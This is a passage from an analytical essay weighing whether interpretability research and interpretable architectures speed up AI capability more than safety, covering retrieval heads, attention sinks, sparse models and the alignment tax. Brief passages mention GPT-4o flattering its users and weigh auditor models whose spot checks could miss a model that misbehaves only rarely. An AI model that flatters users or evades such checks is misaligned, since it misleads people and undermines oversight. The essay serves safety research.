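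Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. Qiu and colleagues extended the context length of their models from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 by changing how the models represent position, with no further training. On RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, the gated model then scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Before the change, the two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that the ordinary model's sinks adapt badly to the change in how it represents position, but they have no rigorous explanation. They released their code and sink-free models.

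### Retrieval heads and the size of the cache

A head puts its attention on the sink when nothing in the text is relevant to it. A separate line of research asked which heads retrieve information from far back in the text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short statement in a long, unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. They scored each head by the fraction of the statement's tokens it copied. A head copies a token if its strongest attention falls on that token in the hidden statement just as the model writes it. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token statement would score 0.9.

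Across about 600 such tests per model, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1 on average. Wu and colleagues called these retrieval heads and found them in all four model families they studied. The retrieval heads in a model stayed largely the same after further training for chat or for longer texts.

The researchers then disabled the retrieval heads to test whether the task depended on them. Disabling the top 50, about 5 per cent of the total, brought every model's score on the task below 50 per cent, while disabling random heads lowered scores far less. In one example, the hidden statement recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. Without its retrieval heads, the model fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. When models invented answers, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the usual attention sink.

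Only a few heads appear to need the whole text. Wu and colleagues suggested discarding most of the cache for the other heads but left the idea to future work. This could save a lot of memory, since Llama-2-7B's cache for 100,000 tokens takes more than 50 gigabytes.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, built such a system. It works in four steps:

1. Every head starts with a mixing value of 1, which means it uses full attention. A value of 0 would mean it sees only the first tokens and the most recent ones, as in StreamingLLM.
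2. The researchers hide ten random passkeys in a long text and train only the mixing values. The training rewards low values but penalises any change in the model's internal vectors while it recalls the passkeys.
3. Heads that keep a high value become retrieval heads and store the whole text.
4. The remaining heads store only a fixed number of first and recent tokens.

In Llama-2-7B, a quarter of the heads kept the full cache. In Llama-3-8B, half did, probably because several heads in that model share each cache, and the system must keep the full cache if any of those heads needs it. The figures below are DuoAttention's best results compared with full attention.

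| Model | Heads with full cache | Memory | Generation speed | Speed of reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 2.55 times smaller | 2.18 times faster | 1.73 times faster |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 1.67 times smaller | 1.50 times faster | 1.63 times faster |

Accuracy barely changed with half the cache. Llama-3-70B scored 79.35 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 79.38 per cent with the full cache, and 47.1 per cent on a programming test, compared with 47.9. StreamingLLM, which treats all heads alike, scored 5.6 per cent on the programming test with the same amount of cache. Letting only selected heads discard earlier tokens apparently does much less harm than making every head do so.

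DuoAttention takes the concept of retrieval heads from Wu and colleagues but finds the heads differently. Xiao and colleagues report that selecting heads by their attention patterns worked much worse than training the mixing values, because a head's attention weights do not measure how much the output depends on it. DuoAttention also keeps far more heads than the 5 per cent that Wu and colleagues identified. An efficiency method called FastGen had already sorted heads by their attention patterns in 2023, so engineers might well have developed something similar without the retrieval-head paper.

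The two projects are nevertheless unusually directly connected, since Guangxuan Xiao, the lead author of both StreamingLLM and DuoAttention, also worked on the retrieval-head paper. Interest in retrieval heads has continued, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same copying score in work on optimising them for long texts.

### Which cases count as interpretability

These designs are spillover from interpretability only if the research behind them was interpretability research, and people draw that boundary in different places.

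A narrow definition of interpretability covers research that sets out to explain how part of a model works and tests the explanation by intervening on that part. Wu and colleagues' paper clearly meets it. They present the work as mechanistic interpretability, took inspiration from induction heads, and disabled the retrieval heads to test their claims. The StreamingLLM team, by contrast, wanted to run models efficiently on long texts, and looked at attention maps to find out why window attention failed.

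A broad definition covers any study of a trained model's internals that informs a design, whatever its purpose. Zhang and colleagues come close to this in their survey, where they count efficiency gains and accept methods from simple magnitude measurements to full circuit discovery. Under the broad definition, StreamingLLM and the learned sink terms also count.

Gated attention fits neither definition well, because the design came before the explanation. Qiu and colleagues became interested in gates after noticing that a gate in an earlier system improved performance even when it had nothing left to select. They later examined attention sinks to understand why gates worked. Another team had used gates in 2023 to stop heads from concentrating their attention too heavily, but its goal was to make models easier to compress.

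The table adds H3 and Hyena, the designs that drew on induction heads, as a single case.

| Case | Research behind the design | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | Induction heads | Yes | Yes |
| DuoAttention | Retrieval heads | Yes | Yes |
| StreamingLLM | Attention maps, studied for efficiency | No | Yes |
| Learned sink terms | Attention sinks and Miller's formula | No | Yes |
| Gated attention | Performance tests, explained afterwards | No | No |
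| **Total** | | **2** | **4** |

The count is four if the discovery of attention sinks was interpretability research, and two if it wasn't. There is a reasonable case that it was, because Xiao and colleagues proposed a mechanism and tested it by removing the first tokens, restoring them, and replacing them with line breaks. Someone who cares more about the method than the motive would count all four.

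On the other hand, engineers could use sinks before interpretability researchers explained them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces sinks to particular parts of that model and finds that removing the learned offsets in the queries greatly weakens them, but it was published more than two years after StreamingLLM. Several groups also noticed the same behaviour independently in 2023. Work on compressing models led to Miller's formula, researchers studying image models found tokens that stored surplus attention, and LM-Infinite used the same combination of first and recent tokens as StreamingLLM. Sinks were so noticeable that someone would probably have found a practical use for them soon anyway.

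The cases added by the wide definition also contribute less capability than the doubled count suggests. StreamingLLM reduces the computing resources needed for long conversations but doesn't make the model better at predicting text, and adding a learned sink token left the performance of small models about the same. Of the designs that deal with sinks, the gate has the clearest measured effect on loss, but neither definition counts it.

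## What the penalty shows about spillover, and what it does not

None of the designs in the last two cases, from H3 to DuoAttention, drew on a network built to be readable. The capability penalty may explain part of this, since a design nobody wants to run should do little for capability, but it blocks only one of the two routes by which spillover happens. It also reduces the safety benefit.

### Both routes in one calculation

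The expected effects of a project on capability and on safety are

capability effect = (chance of adoption × capability gain from use) + (chance of transfer × capability gain from knowledge)

safety effect = (chance of adoption × safety gain from use) + (chance of transfer × safety gain from knowledge)

Adoption means that the developers of leading models build the architecture itself, so the probability of adoption is the same in both lines. Transfer means that they apply something learned from the project to a different model. The probability of transfer can differ between the lines, because developers would apply a lesson about saving memory separately from a lesson about spotting deception.

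A large penalty pushes the chance of adoption towards zero, which removes the first capability term but not the second. The same chance multiplies the safety gain from use, because a readable model protects people only if someone deploys it, so the penalty removes that gain too.

The table compares a high-penalty sparse model, which people can interpret down to its individual connections, with a low-penalty concept module that explains only a network's last step. All the numbers are invented. One point of capability represents a 1 per cent cut in the compute that leading models need, and one point of safety represents a 1 per cent cut in the harmful failures that reach users.

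| | Costly sparse model | Cheap concept module |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Capability gain from use | 5 | 1 |
| Safety gain from use | 40 | 5 |
| Chance that a capability lesson transfers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Capability gain from that lesson | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that a safety lesson transfers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safety gain from that lesson | 10 | 2 |
| **Capability effect** | **0.505** | **0.25** |
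| **Safety effect** | **1.04** | **1.2** |
| **Safety per point of capability** | **2.1** | **4.8** |

The sparse model has a much larger penalty and twice the capability effect, nearly all of it through knowledge. The larger effect follows from the assumption that researchers learn more about how networks work when they can see a network more closely. If the chance of a capability lesson transferring were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the sparse model's capability effect would fall to 0.055 and its safety per point of capability would rise to about 19. The comparison therefore depends on the chance of transfer, which nobody can infer from the penalty.

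Now suppose the sparse model had no penalty and its chance of adoption were also 0.2. Its capability effect would be 1.5 and its safety effect 9. Compared with this case, the penalty cuts the capability effect by two thirds and the safety effect by almost nine tenths. The safety gained per point of capability drops from 6 to 2.1, so in this example the penalty makes the project less safety-differential.

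That happens because using the model gives 8 points of safety for each point of capability, while the knowledge gives only 2. A penalty improves the overall ratio only when use has the worse ratio, which seems an odd assumption about a model whose main attraction is that people can inspect it.

A ratio can also mislead, because a project with a trivial safety effect and no capability effect has a perfect ratio. An alternative is to subtract *X* points of safety for each point of capability. In the example, the penalty then leaves the world better off only if *X* is more than 8.

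### The penalty as evidence of an inherent conflict

Some people think the penalty reflects an inherent conflict between quality and interpretability, which would make the best models uninterpretable. Potts (2025), who says he often meets this view, replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by people. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand.

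This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't answer the objection. A system can be fully inspectable and still have no description short enough for a person to follow. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable language models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit attempts to fully reverse-engineer them.

How far should a measured penalty move someone towards the inherent-conflict view? Bayes' rule gives the answer once we state how likely the penalty would be under each hypothesis. Suppose that if the conflict is inherent, researchers would find a penalty in a new readable design with probability 0.95, the remainder allowing for measurements that miss it. If the methods are merely immature, they would still find one with probability 0.8, because a first attempt has to compete with transformers that thousands of people have refined.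 Someone who starts at 50 per cent then moves to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54

Nearly everyone would predict a penalty, so finding one changes little. Even four independent penalties would raise the figure only from 50 to 67 per cent, and these four are not independent, because all the designs run on chips made for dense arithmetic and use training methods tuned for ordinary transformers. But a readable design with no measurable penalty would have a probability of 0.05 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other, so one such case would lower the figure from 50 to 20 per cent.

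Other observations would separate the hypotheses better. The probabilities here are again invented, and each row starts from 50 per cent.

| Observation | Probability if inherent | Probability if immature | Belief in an inherent conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new readable design has a penalty | 0.95 | 0.8 | 54% |
| The penalty halves in two years while circuits stay as small | 0.2 | 0.7 | 22% |
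| The penalty remains when researchers count only operations on nonzero weights | 0.9 | 0.4 | 69% |
| Much wider sparse models still spread concepts over several nodes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |

The condition about circuits in the second row matters because developers can always shrink a penalty by giving up some readability. The third row would remove the part of the penalty that comes from chips multiplying by zero. The last row would test whether Gao and colleagues' models were too narrow. Typical sparse autoencoders have hidden dimensions in the millions, so there is room to widen the models about a thousandfold.

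Even if we were certain of an inherent conflict, we would not know whether spillover occurs. The conflict would be between two properties of the same network, but spillover through knowledge happens when developers use what researchers learn from a readable network to improve an ordinary one. Engine makers have long studied combustion in research engines with quartz windows. These engines cannot run as hard as production engines and could not be sold, but engineers use what they see through the windows to design the next production engine.

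### Designs that drop out of the sample

Suppose someone finds a readable component that also makes models better. Developers adopt it, and in a few years it is a standard part of transformers. A reviewer who later collects "interpretable architectures" and measures their penalties won't think to include it. The designs still called interpretable are mostly the ones that reduce capability, so the penalty would look consistent even if readability and capability often went together.

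The learned sink term is a small example of spillover. It made sparse circuits cleaner with almost no loss of capability, and it is also part of gpt-oss, which few people would call an interpretable architecture.

This weakens the Bayesian argument further. If the methods are merely immature, 80 of 100 readable designs have a penalty. If half of the other 20 pass into ordinary practice and lose the label, a reviewer finds 90 designs, of which 89 per cent have a penalty. If the conflict is inherent, the same process raises the share from 95 to about 97 per cent. Finding a penalty then raises the probability that the conflict is inherent from 50 per cent to only 52. If all the designs without a penalty lost the label, every design in the sample would have a penalty under either hypothesis, and the reviewer would learn nothing from measuring one more.

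The reported size of the penalty may be biased the other way, because a team has more reason to publish a readable network that loses little capability than one that performs very badly. The published designs could therefore overstate how often readability reduces capability and understate how large the reduction usually is.

A fairer test would fix the sample before anyone looked at performance. Researchers could take every architectural change published over some period and have raters who haven't seen the benchmark results score how much easier each one makes a network to interpret. They could then check whether the changes that make networks easier to interpret hurt performance more than the others do. This would be tedious but not technically hard.

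### Lessons carried from sparse models to dense ones

The best evidence on transfer from a penalised architecture comes from the circuit for nested brackets, which estimates depth by averaging a signal from each opening bracket over the text so far.

In the simplified version below, each opening bracket counts as 1, and the model closes the list with two brackets if the average is above an invented threshold of 0.15.

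| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one | two |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | two | one |

The last two rows show attacks that Gao and colleagues derived from the circuit, and both fooled the sparse model. On the long lists, the model's errors varied with the strength of the one channel that carries the estimate of depth, as they should if the explanation is right. The long lists also fooled dense models of similar capability.

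So a prediction about behaviour did carry over from a model with an enormous penalty to models with none. The dense models may average over the text in the same way, but a network could get worse at long lists for other reasons, so the shared failure does not show that the models share a mechanism.

An attack of this kind finds a failure without fixing it. A developer could turn this lesson into a capability improvement by training on more long lists, or by designing a layer that counts without depending on length. With H3, researchers took that further step by building a layer to fix the failure they had found.

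*Bridges* offer a more direct form of transfer. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two at every attention and feed-forward block. At each connection, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. The training rewards three things:

1. The sparse model predicts text well.
2. Each translation matches the activations it is meant to reproduce.
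3. A hybrid that starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other still gives nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

The third keeps the sparse model close to the dense model's computation, not only its answers. A researcher can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change its value, and send the change across the bridge.

The team tried this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark and set the sparse model's channel for quotation type to its value for a single mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, the prompt ended in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. They pushed a channel towards its value for `while True`, which needs a colon, and the dense model became more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker. They call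 these results preliminary.

With both edits, the researchers deliberately made the dense model err to prove that they had found the right channel. In principle, the same tool could correct a mistaken representation as easily as it corrupts a sound one, but a developer who wants a model to close strings properly could achieve that with much less effort by training it more.

Bridges also limit the claim that a penalty leaves the knowledge term alone. If the lesson requires a sparse partner for the model under study, somebody has to train that partner, which is too expensive for a frontier model. Gao and colleagues instead hope to build a series of sparse models up to roughly the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, or to bridge to a larger model only on a narrow range of text involving, for example, deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals.

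This limit may not favour safety. The recall failure that motivated H3 appeared in two-layer models, so people can learn things useful for capability from very small networks. Strategic deception, however, may not exist in a network as weak as GPT-3. A large penalty that keeps readable models small could therefore limit what people learn about safety more than what they learn about capability, unless the narrow bridges work.

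### Whether interpretability research favours safety

The wider debate is mostly about post-hoc interpretability, because most of the work is on that. Its arguments still matter here, since an interpretable architecture that won't be adopted can affect leading models only as post-hoc research does, through what people learn from it.

Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, list transparency, alignment, robustness and monitoring as areas where researchers can avoid capability externalities. Some safety researchers go beyond this claim about what is possible and argue from history that transparency work has had almost no such externalities, and that no leading model gets its accuracy from it.

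Potts disputes the claim that interpretability has never improved accuracy. His earliest counterexample is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for attributing a network's output to its parts and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, then the main test of image recognition. He also lists H3 and the discovery of "register" tokens, which improved vision transformers. The ImageNet case counts against the claim, but it is more than a decade old.

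Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include even informal study of how models represent position. By that definition, a great deal of progress in AI came from interpretability, but the definition also covers work that nobody would fund as safety research. Those on the other side often use "capability" to mean accuracy, which is too narrow because it leaves out savings in compute and memory that developers can use to build a larger model. At the other extreme, if capability included anything that makes AI products more valuable, nearly all successful safety work would count as capability work, since customers want reliable systems.

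A more careful position is that interpretability has made no *major counterfactual* contribution to capability. Its defenders accept that some architecture papers cite interpretability research, but they doubt that the field would be much further behind without it. This fits the evidence on H3 and Hyena fairly well. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) offers stronger evidence of influence than a citation. It quotes Marius Hobbhahn and his co-author LawrenceC, who report that the researchers behind two capability papers confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. Still, those researchers might have reached the same designs through other work.

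Mckernon and Shovelain's other main example is weaker. They cite DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which worked out how a model's size should grow with training compute and led to a model that beat its competitors. That was a large gain in capability, but it came from comparing the losses of many training runs, which didn't require looking inside a network.

Spillover could also have happened in ways that are harder to test. Interpretability research may have changed how engineers think about transformers, even if no particular discovery depends on it, or a laboratory may have used an interpretability result without telling anyone. Neither would leave much trace in published papers. But such diffuse influence would reach safety researchers too, so this possibility implies larger effects on both safety and capabilities without showing which gains more.

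Interpretability also has few safety successes on record, which makes its lack of major capability gains less comforting. Potts, who is enthusiastic about interpretability, wrote in August 2025 that he had no safety success story to offer. His example is GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users extremely. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no one foresaw the problem or found the fix by analysing the model's circuits or activations.

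If a field has done little for capability and little for safety, the simplest explanation is that its methods are not yet very powerful. Its record is then a poor guide to what will happen when they improve. In a passage that Mckernon and Shovelain quote, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, predicts that if interpretability succeeds well enough to matter, it will accidentally produce "serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". The past record can't refute this prediction about timing.

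Others worry that exploratory research, which tries to explain how transformers work in general, will mostly be used to advance capability, because anyone can use the findings, far more people work on capability than on safety, and capability problems are usually easier. They therefore want interpretability researchers to study narrower questions, such as what a model values. Mckernon and Shovelain likewise consider research into a model's values much safer than research into its plans, because an account of how a model plans could help someone make it plan better. They also think very specific findings carry less risk, and give the example of Neel Nanda's analysis of how one small network does modular arithmetic.

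Counting researchers leaves out how much each new finding is worth to them. One more way to make a model slightly better adds little if there are already hundreds, but the first workable way to detect deception could add a great deal. Suppose a general finding has a 50 per cent chance of reaching capability research, where it is worth 0.2 points, and a 5 per cent chance of reaching safety research, where it is worth 10. Its expected effects are 0.1 points of capability and 0.5 of safety, even though capability researchers are ten times as likely to use it. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, and with other values the headcount argument would hold. Narrow research also has a drawback, since it can only find problems somebody thought to look for.

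It is also hard to tell in advance which findings are narrow. In 2021, for example, a study of how two-layer transformers repeat random tokens would have looked specialised.

Some critics think the contrast between capability and safety is confused because each word covers too many things. Tuning an existing architecture and inventing a new one are both capability research, but interpretability probably helps less with tuning, because an engineer can often test ten small changes in the time it takes someone to explain one. Inventing a new architecture takes ideas about what the old one does well, which is how induction heads came to influence H3. Some capabilities also make a model easier to control. Mckernon and Shovelain treat symbol grounding, which ties a model's internal symbols to the things they stand for, as ambiguous for similar reasons. It might let people express human values in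 terms a model can use, or it might remove a limit on what models can do. They add that an insight into grounding is less dangerous if more compute would remove that limit anyway.

This criticism is right about "interpretability research" as a category, because no single answer covers a probe for deception, a theory of attention and a new kind of transformer. But people still have to decide which projects to pursue, and they can estimate the two effects for each project. The balance can differ even between projects on the same architecture. If Gao and colleagues trained a bridge only on deceptive text, it would mostly serve safety, while an account of how attention counts brackets might serve safety or capabilities. Gao and colleagues also want faster software for sparse arithmetic, to reduce the cost of their models. If it worked, developers with no interest in interpretability could use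 it to train sparse models more cheaply, so an attempt to shrink the penalty could itself cause capability spillover.

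## The penalty as an alignment tax

The penalty affects developers who want safety as well as those who want capability. Under the argument from cost, it is reassuring because it keeps the developers who want capability away from interpretable architectures. But if a readable model takes 100 times as much compute as an ordinary one, even the most careful company in the industry has to use that much more. For that company, the penalty is an alignment tax, provided the readable model is safer.

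### How the idea developed

An early version of the alignment tax was measured in time. Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* compares two AI projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries but takes enough care to have more than a 25 per cent chance of success, and the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky expects the careful project to take at least 50 per cent or two years longer, whichever is less. Some of the extra time goes on transparency. The careful project has to build parts for monitoring the system, has to avoid huge neural networks where people need to check the reasoning, and may have to build a second AI to inspect the first.

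The term "alignment tax" comes from Christiano's 2019 talk. In the passage that Wiktionary quotes, he describes the tax as the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured such a tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave models programming problems with and without a prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse at programming, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. On another language test, the prompt slightly reduced performance at every size. A prompt is a very light intervention, though, and Askell and colleagues warn that their result does not show that heavier ones would have no tax.

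Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the model worse, a development tax takes researchers' time and money, and a time-to-deployment tax delays the release. The capability penalty measures only the performance tax. For example, Madsen and colleagues had to extract and merge hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents to compile Steerling-8B's list of concepts, but a multiplier calculated from the model's loss doesn't include that work.

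### Converting a multiplier into a delay

The compute available for training grows every year, so a developer who accepts a penalty will eventually reach the capability that ordinary models have now. How long that takes depends on the growth rate of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data.

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. An interpretable model with multiplier *k* performs like an ordinary model trained with 1/*k* of the effective compute. Ordinary models had that much *d* years ago, where *g*ᵈ = *k*. The delay is therefore

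*d* = log *k* / log *g*

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6.

The contribution of software is much less certain. A common older estimate is a factor of 3 a year, which makes *g* equal to 15. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The table uses both estimates and a slow case that combines the low ends of the two intervals.

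| Multiplier | Slow growth (*g* = 8) | Older estimate (*g* = 15) | Newer guess (*g* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (invented) | 17 days | 13 days | 9 days |
| 2 (about ProtoT's) | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 8 (the larger ParityTransformer's) | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 100 (low estimate for weight-sparse models) | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 (high estimate for weight-sparse models) | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |

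Even the largest penalty amounts to only a few years of growth, because each year's growth is such a large multiple. If *g* is 15, growth over Yudkowsky's two years would offset a multiplier of 225.

Faster growth shortens the delay but doesn't change the capability gap between two models trained on the same day. If the field moves three times as fast, a one-month delay means about the same capability gap as a three-month delay did before.

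The formula also assumes that interpretable models benefit from every software improvement. If they benefited only from extra computing power, while software also gave ordinary models a threefold gain each year, a multiplier of 8 would become 24 after one year and 72 after two. This is probably too pessimistic, since the Epoch AI piece attributes much of software progress to better data, which should help any architecture. Improvements designed around dense transformers are less likely to carry over.

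A bigger problem is that the multipliers come from small models. The same piece describes a comparison between transformers and the LSTM, an older type of language network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. With *g* at 15, the LSTM's delay grows from about 8 months to 14 over that range. An interpretable architecture's penalty might also grow with scale, or it might shrink. Nobody has compared matched models close to the size of today's leading ones.

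### When the tax rules a method out

A 1.7-year delay leaves a developer 1.7 years behind ordinary models for as long as the penalty lasts. To match today's ordinary models without waiting, the developer needs 100 times the compute.

Training a weight-sparse model to match a frontier model is often physically impossible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. The largest data centre on Epoch's list has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips and, at 40 per cent of its peak speed, could repeat that run in about 10 days. Training a weight-sparse model of the same quality there would take 2.7 to 27 years.

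Waiting does not remove the cost of running the model either. The developer trains a model once but pays for computation every time someone uses it. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. The weight-sparse model would get cheaper too, but customers compare prices on the day they buy. If an answer costs one cent from an ordinary model and a dollar from the sparse one, the sparse model will still be 100 times as expensive after a year in which both prices fall at the same rate.

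How large a penalty a developer can bear depends on the competition. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes competition over performance, cost and date. In one of his scenarios, AI systems suddenly start improving themselves rapidly, and a project that finishes 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. With *g* at 15, a multiplier of only 2.1 causes a delay of 100 days. In another scenario, AI systems take over the economy over several decades. A delay of a few months hardly matters there, but the cost of running the model matters a great deal.

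Ordinary commercial competition may be almost as strict. Leike thinks even a 10 per cent performance tax could be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an online interface can easily switch to another. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used. He adds that the products differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not be the reason.

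### The adoption dilemma

A high alignment tax on an interpretable architecture seems to limit capability spillover through use but also to prevent adoption, so users don't get the safety benefits. If the tax is low, developers might adopt the architecture, but the tax is no longer a reason to think the work favours safety.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe their weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and deploy. Guide Labs, by contrast, promotes its interpretable architecture as efficient. Madsen and colleagues point out that the concept module, already a small part of Steerling-8B, would make up less than 1 per cent of the parameters in a model of frontier size. The architecture would therefore take little extra compute to try, though the module's small size does not guarantee a small loss in performance.

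The high-tax side of the dilemma holds, although it ignores what safety researchers learn from a model that nobody deploys. The low-tax side is weaker than it looks, because a model with a multiplier of 1.1 is still worse than an ordinary one. If every leading developer switched to it and nothing else changed, capability would be set back by about 13 days. So if an architecture's multiplier is above 1 but low enough for developers to accept, they can adopt it without any capability spillover from its use.

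Adopting an interpretable architecture increases capability only if readability saves more compute than the architecture adds. Suppose engineers can see what a model has learned, and this helps them avoid mistakes that would waste 20 per cent of their training compute. The multiplier then drops from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88. The penalty becomes a net saving, and the developer is about 17 days ahead instead of 13 days behind.

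If Leike is right about the market, only multipliers from 1 to about 1.1 allow adoption without this kind of spillover. Most of the measured multipliers are well above that range. There are three ways to widen the range or avoid the problem: compensating developers for the tax, imposing it on their competitors too, or keeping the interpretable model out of the product.

### Benefits that pay for the tax

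Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a model and spends $40 million of it on computation. A multiplier of 1.1 would cost another $4 million a year, a multiplier of 2 another $40 million, and a multiplier of 100 almost $4 billion. If explanations brought in $10 million of extra business a year, that would cover only the $4 million increase.

Customers sometimes choose the model with less raw capability. Leike reports that people significantly preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to follow instructions. That training had a negative alignment tax, so it was easily adopted. Someone could also reasonably call this safety work capability work, since it made language models much more useful.

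Guide Labs hopes that control will sell in a similar way. In its release post for *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company advertises tracing any output to its input, to human-readable concepts and to the training data. It also promises that users can suppress a concept without retraining, and that such controls can replace thousands of safety training examples. Its chief executive, Adebayo, argues more broadly in the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that models should be auditable and steerable from the start.

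The offer is at an early stage. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reports that the company raised $9 million in a round that closed in November 2024 and plans a larger model and paid access for outside developers. By the estimates above, Grok 4 took about 6,600 times as much compute as Steerling-8B. The fact that a start-up is willing to build its whole business on the architecture is therefore weak evidence that a frontier developer would accept it.

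Legal requirements could create demand for interpretability that has little to do with capability. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that opaque models cannot legally be used for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, because the law requires an explanation. He expects interpretability to give companies an advantage in industries that value explanations, and plans to use it commercially.

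A legally acceptable explanation is the most attractive kind of benefit for someone worried about spillover, because it mainly lets a company sell the model it already has, whereas debugging can make the next model better.

However, interpretable language models have competitors here. A mortgage lender works mostly from a table of income, debts and past payments. Rudin found that simple models do about as well as complex ones on this kind of data, so the lender could use a simple model and incur almost no alignment tax. Anthropic's interpretability work, as Amodei describes it, consists mostly of finding features and circuits in finished models, which doesn't reduce their performance. An interpretable architecture therefore has to offer enough beyond these post-hoc methods to justify the penalty. It might do so if courts or regulators required explanations that demonstrably match the model's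 computation, but Steerling-8B could give such an explanation only for its last step.

Some buyers pay large premiums for reliability. Yudkowsky says that NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects at 100 times the cost per line. But a space agency can't repair a probe after launch and doesn't lose customers to a cheaper rival. The same reasoning might justify a very expensive interpretable model in a few military or industrial systems, while leaving chatbots and coding assistants as they are.

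### Making everyone pay

In their Alignment Forum introduction to the term, Markovial and Dakara credit Christiano with two ways of dealing with an alignment tax. One is to reduce it, and the other is for companies and governments to be willing to pay it.

Developers are more willing to accept the penalty if their rivals must accept it too. With *g* at 15, a law or agreement that required every developer to use an architecture with a multiplier of 1.1 would set them all back by 13 days and leave their relative positions about the same. But a developer that was not covered, or that cheated, would gain 13 days on the others. The gain would be 9 months for a multiplier of 8 and 20 months for a multiplier of 100. Agreements are therefore most fragile for the architectures that have so far been the most interpretable.

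Such a law would also have to define readability. Amodei opposes mandatory interpretability tests for now because it isn't clear what a law should ask for. He prefers to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. His reasoning applies even more strongly to requirements for architectures. If the law only required human-readable concepts, a company could add a module to the last layer and leave everything below it opaque. If it set a maximum circuit size, it would favour one measure of interpretability over others that sometimes conflict with it.

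A leading country could also bear the alignment tax alone and stay ahead. Amodei argues that controls on chip exports to China could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability. He means time for research on methods, but the same lead could also offset the penalty of an interpretable architecture. By the formula, with *g* at 15, one year covers a multiplier of 15 and two years cover 225. That is enough for something like the ParityTransformer, with time to spare, but only for the lower part of the estimated range for weight-sparse models. It would also use up the lead, which governments might want for other precautions.

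### Interpretable models as auditors

A developer could avoid the performance penalty by selling an ordinary model and using an interpretable one only to check it. Yudkowsky's idea of a second AI that inspects the first was an early version of this approach.

Leike argues that a large alignment tax could be affordable in automated alignment research, where AI systems do the work of safety researchers. These systems don't compete for customers, so they can be much less efficient. Suppose the safety work on a new model would normally cost 1 per cent as much as developing the model. A tax of 1,000 per cent would make that work 11 times as expensive, raising it to 11 per cent of the development cost. Leike concludes that a tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable in some circumstances.

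With a multiplier of 100, however, the same safety work would cost as much as the model, and with a multiplier of 1,000 it would cost ten times as much. A developer with a weight-sparse auditor would have to use it sparingly. If the auditor cost 100 times as much per answer as the product and checked one answer in a thousand, it would add 10 per cent to the cost of running the product. Spot checks could reveal a common fault but would probably miss a model that misbehaves only rarely.

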